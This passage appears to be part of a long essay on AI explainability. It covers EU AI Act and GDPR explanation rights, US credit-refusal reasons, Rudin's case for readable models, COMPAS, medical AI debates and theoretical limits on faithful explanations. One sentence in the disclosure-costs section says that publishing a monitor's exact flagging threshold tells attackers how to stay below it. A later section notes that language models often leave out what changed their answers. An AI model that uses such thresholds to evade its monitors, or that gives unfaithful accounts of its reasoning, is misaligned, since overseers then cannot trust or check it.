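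| Notice that one is dealing with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Explanation to affected persons (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, with the doubts described below |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring (including Articles 13 and 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

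The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on developers of the most advanced models since August 2026. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the amendments left the substance of Annex III unchanged and that medical devices remain within the high-risk rules. But the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product law already gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be relaxed for those products. So developers of diagnostic software can't yet be sure exactly what they will have to show.

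The exemption for existing systems matters more than the delay. If a high-risk system is already on the market when its duties begin, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Further copies of the same model are also exempt. A neural network for loan decisions that a bank bought in 2026 could therefore stay exempt until it is significantly redesigned, and it is unclear whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change. Public authorities must make their existing systems comply by August 2030, but private banks have no such deadline.

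Exempting systems by date of sale is disproportionate in one respect, because the date doesn't indicate how much harm a system can do. The rule may even exempt the more dangerous system, since the applicants an old network assesses may have changed. The exemption does spare companies from reassessing products they designed under earlier rules, but a final deadline for everyone would have done so too.

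### What a scored person can demand

Under *Article 86* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, a person affected by a decision that an operator bases on the output of an Annex III system can demand a clear and meaningful explanation. It must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are excluded.

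BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, campaigned for the article. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision about credit, work or housing if they don't know why it was made. This is the best argument for the right to explanation, and it implies that an explanation fails if it is too vague to support a challenge.

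The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not extend to patients diagnosed with the help of most diagnostic aids, even though a missed tumour is worse than a refused loan. These aids are high-risk because they are medical devices, and they do not appear in Annex III, although triage systems for emergency patients do. Doctors' own duties to inform patients may explain the omission, but those duties predate diagnostic software and may not cover its role.

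It is also uncertain whether anyone can use the right yet. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave 2 August 2026 as the right's starting date, and the later amendments don't postpone it. But the article applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A court could decide that a system only has to be on the list, or that nobody can use the right until those rules apply. The exemption for older systems might also block the right.

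For now, a refused applicant in the EU should rely on data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions made solely by automated means. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, doubts that Article 86 will add much to this. However, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person took part.

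The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit assessment. She asked the credit agency how it had reached this result, and the agency resisted, citing trade secrets.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about them would have led to a different result.

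The ruling agrees closely with the technical evidence. The court rejected the complete printout, which nobody can use, and pointed towards counterfactual explanations, which a bank can check by rerunning its network. Because the court used the word "actually", a company that relies on a simpler model to imitate the network's scores takes a legal risk as well as a technical one, since the simpler model may describe principles the network never applied. The court did not say how a company should identify the principles a deep network applies, and on present evidence that is much harder than finding a counterfactual.

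A decision may still count as solely automated when a bank's officers can overrule the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank that normally refuses everyone below 70 probably draws strongly on the score.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used deep networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell them how to get the reasons. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty is the same whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision.

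The official commentary on the rules says that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors the lender used, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the person. "Length of employment" is an acceptable reason, even if the applicant can't tell whether it was too short or too long.

For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways to pick the main reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, an applicant scored 64 and needed 70:

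| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 24 | 26 | 31 |
| Late payments | 18 | 24 | 22 |
| Time in job | 22 | 21 | 22 |
| Total | 64 | 71 | 75 |

The applicant lost most on late payments (6 points) compared with people who just passed, but most on income (7 points) compared with everyone. Both answers are correct and lawful, but they suggest different plans for the next application. The first comparison is probably more useful to someone who wants to reach 70.

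The method assumes that each factor has its own points, as in a traditional points table. A deep network doesn't assign points, so a lender has to calculate them with something like Shapley values, which have all the problems of attribution. The American duty is easy to enforce and covers far more decisions than Article 86 does, but it applies only to credit and requires lenders to tell applicants less than the Court of Justice does. A lender could satisfy both requirements by giving the main reasons together with two or three tested changes that would have led to approval.

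### What disclosure costs

Companies most often object that transparency would expose their trade secrets. A credit agency that published its whole model would give its rivals years of work. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court held that secrecy doesn't automatically defeat a request for information. The company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides what the applicant may see. This seems a good solution, because an applicant seldom needs the secret part. But someone refused a €10 phone contract may wait years for an answer, as the customer in this case did.

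Privacy can be a reason for more transparency or for less. A model can reveal details of the people in its training data, and an explanation that compares an applicant with "a similar borrower" may identify a neighbour. But a bank can't show that its network treats ethnic groups equally unless someone knows each applicant's ethnic group. The July 2026 amendments therefore let developers and operators process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do and they delete it afterwards.

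Disclosure also lets people game a system. Suppose loan applicants learn that the network favours people with three bank accounts. Many will open a third account, which doesn't make them any likelier to repay, and the network will become less accurate. If they learn that it penalises late payments, they may start paying on time, which is what the bank wants. A factor that stops working once people know about it is weak grounds for refusing a loan. The risk of gaming is a much stronger reason to withhold explanations in fraud detection, where fraudsters have the most to gain from them.

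Explanations can help attackers too. If a score were a weighted sum of 60 inputs plus a constant, anyone who obtained 61 suitably varied scores could solve for every weight and copy the model. If each explanation listed the weights, a single one would reveal nearly the whole model. Copying a deep network takes far more queries, but detailed explanations still give the attacker more information. An operator that publishes the exact threshold at which its monitor flags an agent's actions tells attackers how to stay below it.

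Finally, transparency can burden readers. A bank could send every applicant 40 pages and claim to be fully transparent, but the one useful sentence would go unread. Sending less is cheaper and more helpful, so companies should choose carefully what to send, but they shouldn't use this as a reason to withhold the full record from people who can read it.

Most of these drawbacks come from showing everything to everyone, and they are much smaller when a certifier or regulator examines the details in confidence and the public receives the results. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office powers to inspect the systems it supervises. It can enter business premises, order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and fine companies that mislead it. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain a company's documentation through the national authority.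 The public then has to trust the inspectors, who should publish their methods and findings even when they can't publish the model.

### Models with many uses

Risk tiers depend on a system's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no specific one. The same chatbot may suggest a film to one person and tell another whether their chest pain can wait until morning. Because its developer describes it as a general assistant, the Act mostly requires a notice that it is a machine. Smith and colleagues found in a survey that people want more than that when the stakes are higher.

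Defenders of tiers based on use reasonably argue that a model has no single error rate that an assessor could certify. It may be excellent at summarising contracts and poor at judging farm incomes, and only a test of the particular use will show this. The company that chooses the use is also in the best position to test it. If every general model had to meet the standard for medical devices, people who wanted help with low-risk tasks, such as writing a birthday poem, would pay for the tests.

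The Act tries to cover the gap in two ways. First, it places some duties on the providers of all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the providers of the most powerful, who must assess and reduce risks that could spread widely. Second, anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes responsible for it as its provider. If the bank began scoring applicants with an ordinary chatbot, it would take on the developer's duties.

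The bank might not be able to carry out these duties. Under the amended rules, the original developer must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the bank with a duty to document a model that it can't examine. The lawful course would be to choose another model, but a small lender may not read the terms.

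This arrangement doesn't cover the person with chest pain, because no company has chosen the medical use and the Act doesn't treat private individuals as operators. The developer may still know that many people ask medical questions.

Lawmakers could consider the foreseeable uses of a system as well as those its developer intends. The July 2026 amendments already do this for intimate images made without the consent of the people shown. Even if the developer never intended a system to make such images, the amendments ban it when they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A similar rule for transparency might require the developer of a widely used chatbot to publish its error rates for the most common high-stakes questions, such as those about symptoms, medicines and debts. The developer would have to study what people ask, which raises privacy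 problems, and someone would have to decide which questions are common enough to include. The rule would still cost much less than certifying the model for every use, and users could see how often the chatbot gets such questions wrong.

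## Should high-stakes decisions be left to models that people can read?

Under the AI Act, a bank that uses a deep network to assess borrowers must disclose certain facts about the network, but it doesn't have to show that it needs one. A points table or a short list of rules might predict repayment just as well, and a loan officer could read all of it. Rudin argues that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

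### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because a perfect one could replace the network. If an explanation is right for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in. Rudin concludes that nobody can rely on the explanation or on the network it explains. A readable model avoids this problem because the rules people read are the ones it uses to make its decisions.

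This argument applies to explanations that imitate the whole network, but not to tested counterfactuals. Rudin objects that counterfactuals don't help people combine the model's output with facts the model never received. A loan officer who knows about an applicant's new job can't work out from a counterfactual how many points it should add. With a points table, the officer could look up the points for the new income.

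The bank might still prefer the network if it were much more accurate, so Rudin's case also depends on the claim that complex models usually have no significant advantage when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or income. Reading a model can also lead to better predictions. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. Accuracy varied by at most 1% between methods, but the team improved its predictions significantly by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

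### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the courts' secret rearrest score, which requires answers to more than 130 questions. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, compared it with short lists of rules. This one is typical:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new criminal charge within two years.
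2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three past offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

A program called CORELS wrote the list by minimizing

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.005, each extra rule has to correct the predictions for at least 0.5% of people, or about 31 of the roughly 6,200 in each training set. The program discards groups of lists once it can show that none could beat the best list found so far. In about a minute, it proves that no other list built from the same conditions would score better on the training data.

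Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. They divided the records into ten parts and, for each part, tested a list built from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. Accuracy typically varied by almost two percentage points from one part to another, so the half-point difference doesn't show that either is more accurate. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did no better, and a list that used only age and past offences did about as well.

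This is good evidence that the courts gain little from COMPAS's secrecy, but weaker evidence about deep networks, because COMPAS isn't one. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that people could probably read it if its owner published it. The records may also contain too little information for any method to do much better. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, people who predicted reoffending and received immediate feedback were right 64% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a simple statistical model.

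*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the news organisation ProPublica had kept too many people who reoffended when it compiled the data. Correcting this lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changes COMPAS's accuracy. On the corrected data, predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right 63.8% of the time, about two percentage points less often than COMPAS. That prediction would be useless to a judge, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of what either method contributes.

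Angelino and colleagues also had to turn COMPAS's scores, which run from 1 to 10, into yes-or-no predictions, and they counted scores of 5 or higher as a yes. A judge can see the difference between a 5 and a 10, but this list makes no such distinction. Other readable models do, such as a table Rudin shows in which the total points from five items correspond to risks from 11.9% to 95.3%.

The readable rules, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted new charges for black people more often than for white people. But anyone can see why, because the rules use only age, sex and past offences. Black people in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white people. A defence lawyer can ask whether those records reflect more crime or more policing.

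Researchers have had to guess how COMPAS, a recidivism prediction model, calculates its scores. ProPublica accused it of racial bias after an analysis that assumed risk changes steadily with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) partly reconstructed the score in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They found that this assumption was probably false, and that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race once age is treated properly.

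A long questionnaire also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of answers, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 answers is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three answers, it is about 3%. A mistake in one of three answers is more likely to change the result, but the defendant is much more likely to notice it.

### How large is the accuracy gap?

Recent evidence mostly supports Rudin for tabular data, which consist of rows of facts in fixed columns, like the bank's loan files. A leading readable design, the explainable boosting machine, gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

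score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₆₀(x₆₀)

A loan officer can look up an applicant's income on one curve and their late payments on another, and see how many points each contributed. However, separate curves can't make the same debt count against a low earner and in favour of a high earner, as the network in an earlier example did. To allow this, the developer can add a grid that combines income and debt. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that adding such pairs of inputs can substantially improve accuracy. But sixty inputs form 1,770 pairs, so the developer has to choose a few to keep the model readable.

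In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine, which people can read, scored 0.8430 out of 1. XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, also scored 0.8430, and a neural network scored 0.8432. TabICL, a large network pretrained to handle new tables, scored 0.8440 but took about 19 minutes to assess the 88,413 people in the test. The explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second.

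Results elsewhere are more mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its predictions readable. The network beat the established readable models on nearly every dataset, which suggests that those models lose some accuracy, but it was slightly less accurate than XGBoost on three datasets. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changed the last stage of TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted average of known cases. The new version was right 82.88% of the time across 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the original. It is only partly readable, because users can see which known cases counted most, but an opaque network still determines which cases are similar.

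The accuracy lost by using readable models may be concentrated in difficult cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compared readable rules with XGBoost for allocating donated kidneys, using 21,574 test cases. The rules were essentially as accurate as XGBoost where two forms of certification supported their decision, and most of their extra errors came from kidneys with only one. The rules passed the kidneys they couldn't decide on to XGBoost, which decided 70.4% of them correctly.

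Leaderboards make the gap look larger. In *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated comparison of methods for tabular data, the leading entries are neural networks and large collections of decision trees. In later results in *TabAbax* (2026), a network called Kumo-Tabular wins 94.6% of its comparisons with other methods. But a win rate doesn't show the size of each win. In the cardiovascular study, a lead of 0.001 would have counted as a win for TabICL over the readable model.

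Developers may also give up on readable models too early. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions. A bank disappointed with one method should therefore try several others. Methods that are designed to find very short models also took significantly longer to train.

Whether a small gap in accuracy matters depends on the use. A difference of 0.2 percentage points means 20 more wrong decisions in 10,000 loan applications, and the bank might offset those errors by spotting one faulty input. In a screening programme that reads a million scans, it means 2,000 more errors, some of which could be fatal.

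### Where there is no readable rival

Scans are also much harder to judge with a readable model. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a single pixel means nothing by itself, unlike a glucose level in a patient's record. A rule about the brightness of pixel 40,112 would be short, but no doctor could make sense of it.

Rudin accepts that deep networks do much better on images, but argues that developers can make the networks partly readable without losing accuracy. For example, a network can compare parts of a scan with known cases. A doctor can judge whether the cases look alike, but can't follow how the network measured the similarity.

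Researchers have hardly tested how much accuracy models would lose if they were designed to be readable from the start. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that such models remain largely unexplored and that only 18.8% of studies used any explanation method. Those that did reported slightly more accurate tumour outlines, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

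For language and open-ended tasks, there is no readable alternative to opaque models. A rule can find the word "deposit" in a contract, but no set of rules that a person could read would let a computer summarise whatever contract it is given or answer a patient's questions about chest pain. Anyone who wants these services has to use an opaque model or pay a person to do the work.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

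The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has long accepted this kind of opacity. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. A plausible theory also misled surgeons into removing far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer to stop the disease returning, until trials showed that the extra removal didn't help. London concludes that doctors should judge a model by careful tests of the specific task it will perform, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is readable could lead to avoidable deaths.

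London also thinks that readable models can mislead. In a well-known case, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Researchers preferred a less accurate, readable model that they could correct. London replies that the network was right about who would die under the care hospitals normally gave, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. People can make the same mistake with a readable model if they take its associations for causes. But they have to notice the pattern to prevent the mistake, and that is much easier with a readable model.

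Cinà and colleagues answer that hospitals don't have to choose between testing a model and understanding it. Explanations can help researchers reject an implausible model before they spend money on a trial. Trials also have weaknesses, since their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice and their results can quickly go out of date. They consider the comparison with drugs misleading, because hospitals let only trained specialists operate complex equipment such as X-ray machines, and they add that it would be better to know how lithium works too.

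Another reply is that a trial measures average results. Suppose 300 of 10,000 patients die under normal care, and 250 of another 10,000 die when doctors use new software. The software passes, even if 20 of 200 patients with a rare condition die when doctors use it, compared with 10 of 200 under normal care. Larger trials that report results for each group of patients would reduce this problem, but a patient still couldn't learn from them why the software advised against an operation.

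How much a readable model matters depends on what the decision does to the person. A patient mostly wants to get better, and may reasonably choose the treatment with the best record. Someone refused bail or a loan may want to contest the judgement made about them, and the model's good average accuracy doesn't help them do that. Babic and colleagues, whom Pearson quotes in HealthExec, doubt that healthcare gains much from requiring explainable AI, but they accept that in some contexts people may prefer to give up some accuracy for procedural fairness.

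### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more trustworthy or less biased, and that thorough validation would protect patients better. A heat map doesn't show a doctor what the network found in a scan, so the doctor has to rely on intuition. They think explanations are more useful for studying a model's general behaviour.

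The methods have not improved enough to resolve this. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still finds that post hoc explanations are unstable, have limited faithfulness and lack clinical testing. Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem is mostly with images. If an explanation cites a patient's weight and glucose level, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible grounds for a prediction, but the explanation may still be unfaithful to the model.

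Rudin agrees with Ghassemi and colleagues that post hoc explanations are a poor safeguard, but they differ on the remedy. The choice between their remedies depends largely on whether a readable model of similar accuracy exists. If one does, Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism gives a hospital no reason to avoid it, and the hospital can also validate it.

If no readable model exists, people have to rely mainly on validation, which is often inadequate. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a 2026 review, found that only a few studies tested their models on data from other hospitals. Rudin describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which identified the machine rather than the disease. Such a network could do well at the hospital where it was trained but badly elsewhere. An opaque model that nobody has tested outside its own hospital therefore doesn't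 meet London's standard either.

### Are people any easier to read?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. A bank employee may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it and then invent a respectable reason. Judges give reasons in ordinary terms, such as the seriousness of an offence, and nobody asks them to describe the activity of their brain cells. Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithmic decisions should be explained in the same way.

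Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, and accept that nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis, but they object to the demand to inspect a system's inner workings. In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords recommended delaying the use of deep networks in decisions with a substantial effect on people's lives until the networks could generate full explanations of their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues warn that such rules could keep better systems out of the fields that would gain most from them.

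Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument that it is a mistake to demand more transparency from opaque AI because it is already at least as transparent as people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

Both premises are open to doubt. People often misreport their motives, but a lawyer can question a witness, and colleagues can compare a judge's reasons with the judge's later decisions. A language model also gives reasons in ordinary terms, but the hint experiments described earlier showed that it often leaves out what changed its answer. The second premise does not account for scale, because a fault in a widely used network affects applicants at many branches, while a prejudiced loan officer affects those at one.

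Zerilli and colleagues also assume that transparency means giving up some accuracy, because deep networks tend to outperform models that people can inspect. When a readable model is equally accurate, a bank gives up nothing by choosing it, and the difficulty of understanding how its loan officers make decisions doesn't justify buying a network that is also hard to understand.

### Which decisions each argument covers

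Rudin's argument is convincing for decisions about credit, bail or benefits that are based on a file of meaningful facts. In these cases, readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones, and the people affected need reasons they can check and contest. Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. In *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, Guillaud (2026) reports a similar proposal by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a few conditions they could apply in their head.

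Such a ban would require someone to decide how close in accuracy two models must be to count as equal. Rudin's weaker proposal avoids much of this difficulty by requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurately readable methods do the same job. A bank considering a network could then also see how much accuracy, if any, it would gain by buying it.

The arguments of London and of Ghassemi and colleagues fit medical scans better, because accuracy can save lives and doctors have no fully readable alternative. They support using opaque models that have passed tests at several hospitals for the same task and kinds of patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act alone, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. For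 predictions from patient records, a hospital should test a readable model first. If the model fails mainly on uncertain cases, as the kidney rules did, doctors could use it for the clear cases and examine the rest themselves with help from an opaque model.

Zerilli and colleagues' argument applies to the form an explanation should take in any of these fields. An applicant needs a few relevant reasons rather than a list of weights, but the reasons still have to be true.

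None of these arguments justifies leaving a high-stakes decision to a general chatbot. No readable model has comparable abilities, and a chatbot has no single task on which a trial could establish its accuracy. A bank can still use a language model for a narrower job, such as copying the date and amount of each salary payment from an applicant's bank statements. A readable points table could then turn those figures into a score. The loan officer could check the figures against the statements and work out the score by hand.

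## Could any person understand a complete explanation of a very complex network?

Nobody has a readable model that can summarise any contract or answer a patient's questions, so a complete account of how a computer does these things has to describe a very large network. The full list of weights is one such account. Suzuki and Wang estimate that just reading it would take 14 years for a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 56 billion bits, and a person reading English at about 238 words a minute without sleep would get through roughly 4 billion bits a year. (A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and a plain character takes 7.) For comparison, the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or at most 233,000 bits.

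A shorter explanation might exist. The phrase "the distance between two numbers" describes what the six weights of the distance network compute, and perhaps a book could describe what 7 billion parameters compute.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang prove that if an AI system performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both completely faithful and interpretable by people. They judge interpretability only by length. A short explanation may still be baffling, but nobody can interpret one that is too long to read, so they only need to show that a completely faithful explanation of such a system can't be short.

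Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, written C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the output y from the input x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it can be much shorter than one that contains the whole list.

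The log-perplexity, −log₂ Q(y|x), measures performance, where Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the right output. It is 0 bits when that probability is one, 1 bit when it is one half, and about 10 bits when it is one in a thousand.

An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate Q(y|x), the probability of output y given input x, for every possible output and to any desired precision. This excludes tricks such as giving every model a serial number and calling the number an explanation.

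The proof uses the explanation to store outputs. Suppose that, for some input, the model gives "yes" a probability of 1/2, and "no" and "unsure" 1/4 each. A line divided into stretches of those lengths can be labelled in binary, with 0 for "yes", 10 for "no" and 11 for "unsure". The labels are 1, 2 and 2 bits long, which is exactly −log₂ Q(y|x). Probabilities that are not powers of 1/2 need a few extra bits.

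Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the probabilities, redraw the line and turn a label back into an output. The explanation and the label together therefore work as a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). If the explanation is L bits long, then

L + 2 log₂(L + 1) − log₂ Q(y|x) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The logarithm of L accounts for the information needed to mark where the explanation ends and the label begins. The constant c, which may be negative, is the same for every model, input and output. Averaging both sides over the cases the model is given yields the theorem. If the right outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

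Suzuki and Wang think that developers can't simplify the world and won't accept worse models, and that people should therefore give up on completely faithful explanations. They want regulators to assume that every explanation of a very complex network is incomplete.

### How long does the explanation have to be?

Suzuki and Wang don't calculate a length for any real task because they consider the complexity of a real environment practically impossible to compute. They rely instead on the fact that programmers have never got good writing out of short programs and have succeeded only with very large models. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that this will remain so.

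It is easy to work out the most that the theorem could require. A program can always produce y by containing it, so C(y|x) can exceed the length of y only by a small constant. Leaving the constants aside, this limits the required length of an explanation for one input:

| Output | Length | Most the theorem can require |
|---|---|---|
| Loan score from 0 to 100 | 7 bits | 1 character |
| Answer of 500 words | 19,600 bits | 2,800 characters, or one page |
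| Image of 512 by 512 pixels | 6.3 million bits | 900,000 characters, or 160,000 words |

For the applicant who scored 64, the explanation "64" is completely faithful in this sense because it fixes the output, but it is useless to the applicant, who wanted to know the reason for the score. Similarly, when the output is a page of text, the theorem never requires an explanation longer than a page.

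The model's log-perplexity lowers these figures further. If a good language model needs one bit per character to predict the page, that takes up 2,800 of the 19,600 bits and leaves at most 2,400 characters for the explanation. The reduction is usually much greater for images. Countless pictures would satisfy a request for a dog on a beach, so no model can assign high probability to the exact pixels of any one. An image model may therefore satisfy all its users and still do badly on the theorem's measure of performance.

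Suzuki and Wang anticipate the worry that log-perplexity could account for the whole bound, and construct a case in which it doesn't. In their case, the only right output is a long string without any pattern. A model that always produces this string has a log-perplexity of zero, so its explanation must be about as long as the string. This is correct, but the explanation is long only because it has to contain the string.

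The argument has more force against an explanation of the whole model. Suzuki and Wang observe that such an explanation must be at least as long as the longest one for a single input, give or take a constant. That bound adds little, but the same proof works if x is a list of questions and y is the list of answers. Suppose a model reliably gives the correct birth dates of a million people born in the same century. Each date takes about 15 bits, and no formula derives the dates from the names, so a complete explanation needs about 15 million bits, or more than two million characters. Reading them would take 27 hours. Few people would call the result an explanation, and most would be satisfied with being told that the model has stored a million birth dates.

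The theorem also covers a model's internals if the activations count as part of the output. A completely faithful explanation would then have to reproduce every activation, which could take far more text. A developer repairing the loan network would have no use for most of that text.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the length of the shortest complete explanation is therefore between a lower limit of this kind and 56 billion bits. This range is very wide, and no general method can calculate a Kolmogorov complexity. Developers often train small networks to imitate large ones, which shows that some shortening is possible, but the small networks are still much too long to read and usually perform somewhat worse. Very probably, nobody could read a complete account of a large language model, though the failure to find a short one is stronger evidence for this than the theorem.

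### Explanations that may be slightly wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second, simpler function that may make mistakes. For a model f, Rao defines

ε(k) = the smallest error of any explanation g with K(g) ≤ k

where K(g) is the length of the shortest program that computes g. A longer explanation never has to be less accurate, so ε(k) falls or stays level as k grows. It reaches zero when k reaches K(f), and not before, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would compute the same function with a program shorter than the shortest one.

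Rudin similarly said that a perfect explanation would be the model itself. But Rao's limit depends on the length of the shortest program, not the number of weights. If a network with a million weights only computes the distance between two numbers, one line explains it exactly.

Some error is unavoidable below the limit, but it may be tiny. The loan network might look like this (the figures are invented):

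| Explanation | Scores it predicts to within 5 points |
|---|---|
| One sentence | 55% |
| One page | 85% |
| Fifty pages | 97% |
| All the weights | 100% |

A bank that chose the one-page version would need to know who is in the other 15%. If they are mostly farmers, the page fails for the people most likely to need it. Rao therefore distinguishes the average error from the worst error on any input, which can be much larger than the average.

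Most possible functions have no short explanation. If a bank knows 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible applicants, and 2 to the power of about a million possible rules for approving or refusing them. Only a tiny share of these rules, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹, can be written as a program of 10,000 bits or fewer. Rao's paper reports that for a random function, any explanation much simpler than the function itself must have a substantial error.

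But training doesn't pick functions at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network can deal with new cases only because it has learned regularities in its data, and that these regularities make a short description possible. A network that had only memorised random labels would be impossible to summarise, but it would also be useless for new applicants. This is a good reason to expect that much of what a useful network does can be described fairly briefly, although the facts it has stored would still have to be listed at length.

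Even well-behaved functions can need very long explanations if they have many inputs. Rao proves that for functions whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A table with ten values of each input needs 100 entries for two inputs, a million for six and 10⁶⁰ for the bank's sixty. The bank's network has a far shorter description than that, because its weights describe it exactly and fit on a disk. An explanation that covers only a small region, such as applicants similar to this one, can be far simpler and still accurate there.

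Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error, and that some current proposals implicitly demand the impossible. A law would demand the impossible if it required a short text that matched a complex network on every input. In the case of the refused phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice asked for something much more modest, an intelligible account of how the procedure had used one person's data.

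### A short explanation can be hard to find

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing millions of games against itself, starting with only the rules. Its training code and the starting point for its random numbers determine the final weights, so together they are a complete description of the network, and a short one by the standard of Kolmogorov complexity. But someone who wants to know why AlphaZero sacrificed a knight would have to repeat the training and end up with the same unreadable weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is likewise shorter than the original and no easier to understand. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores the time a program takes to run, and Suzuki and Wang leave limits on time to future work.

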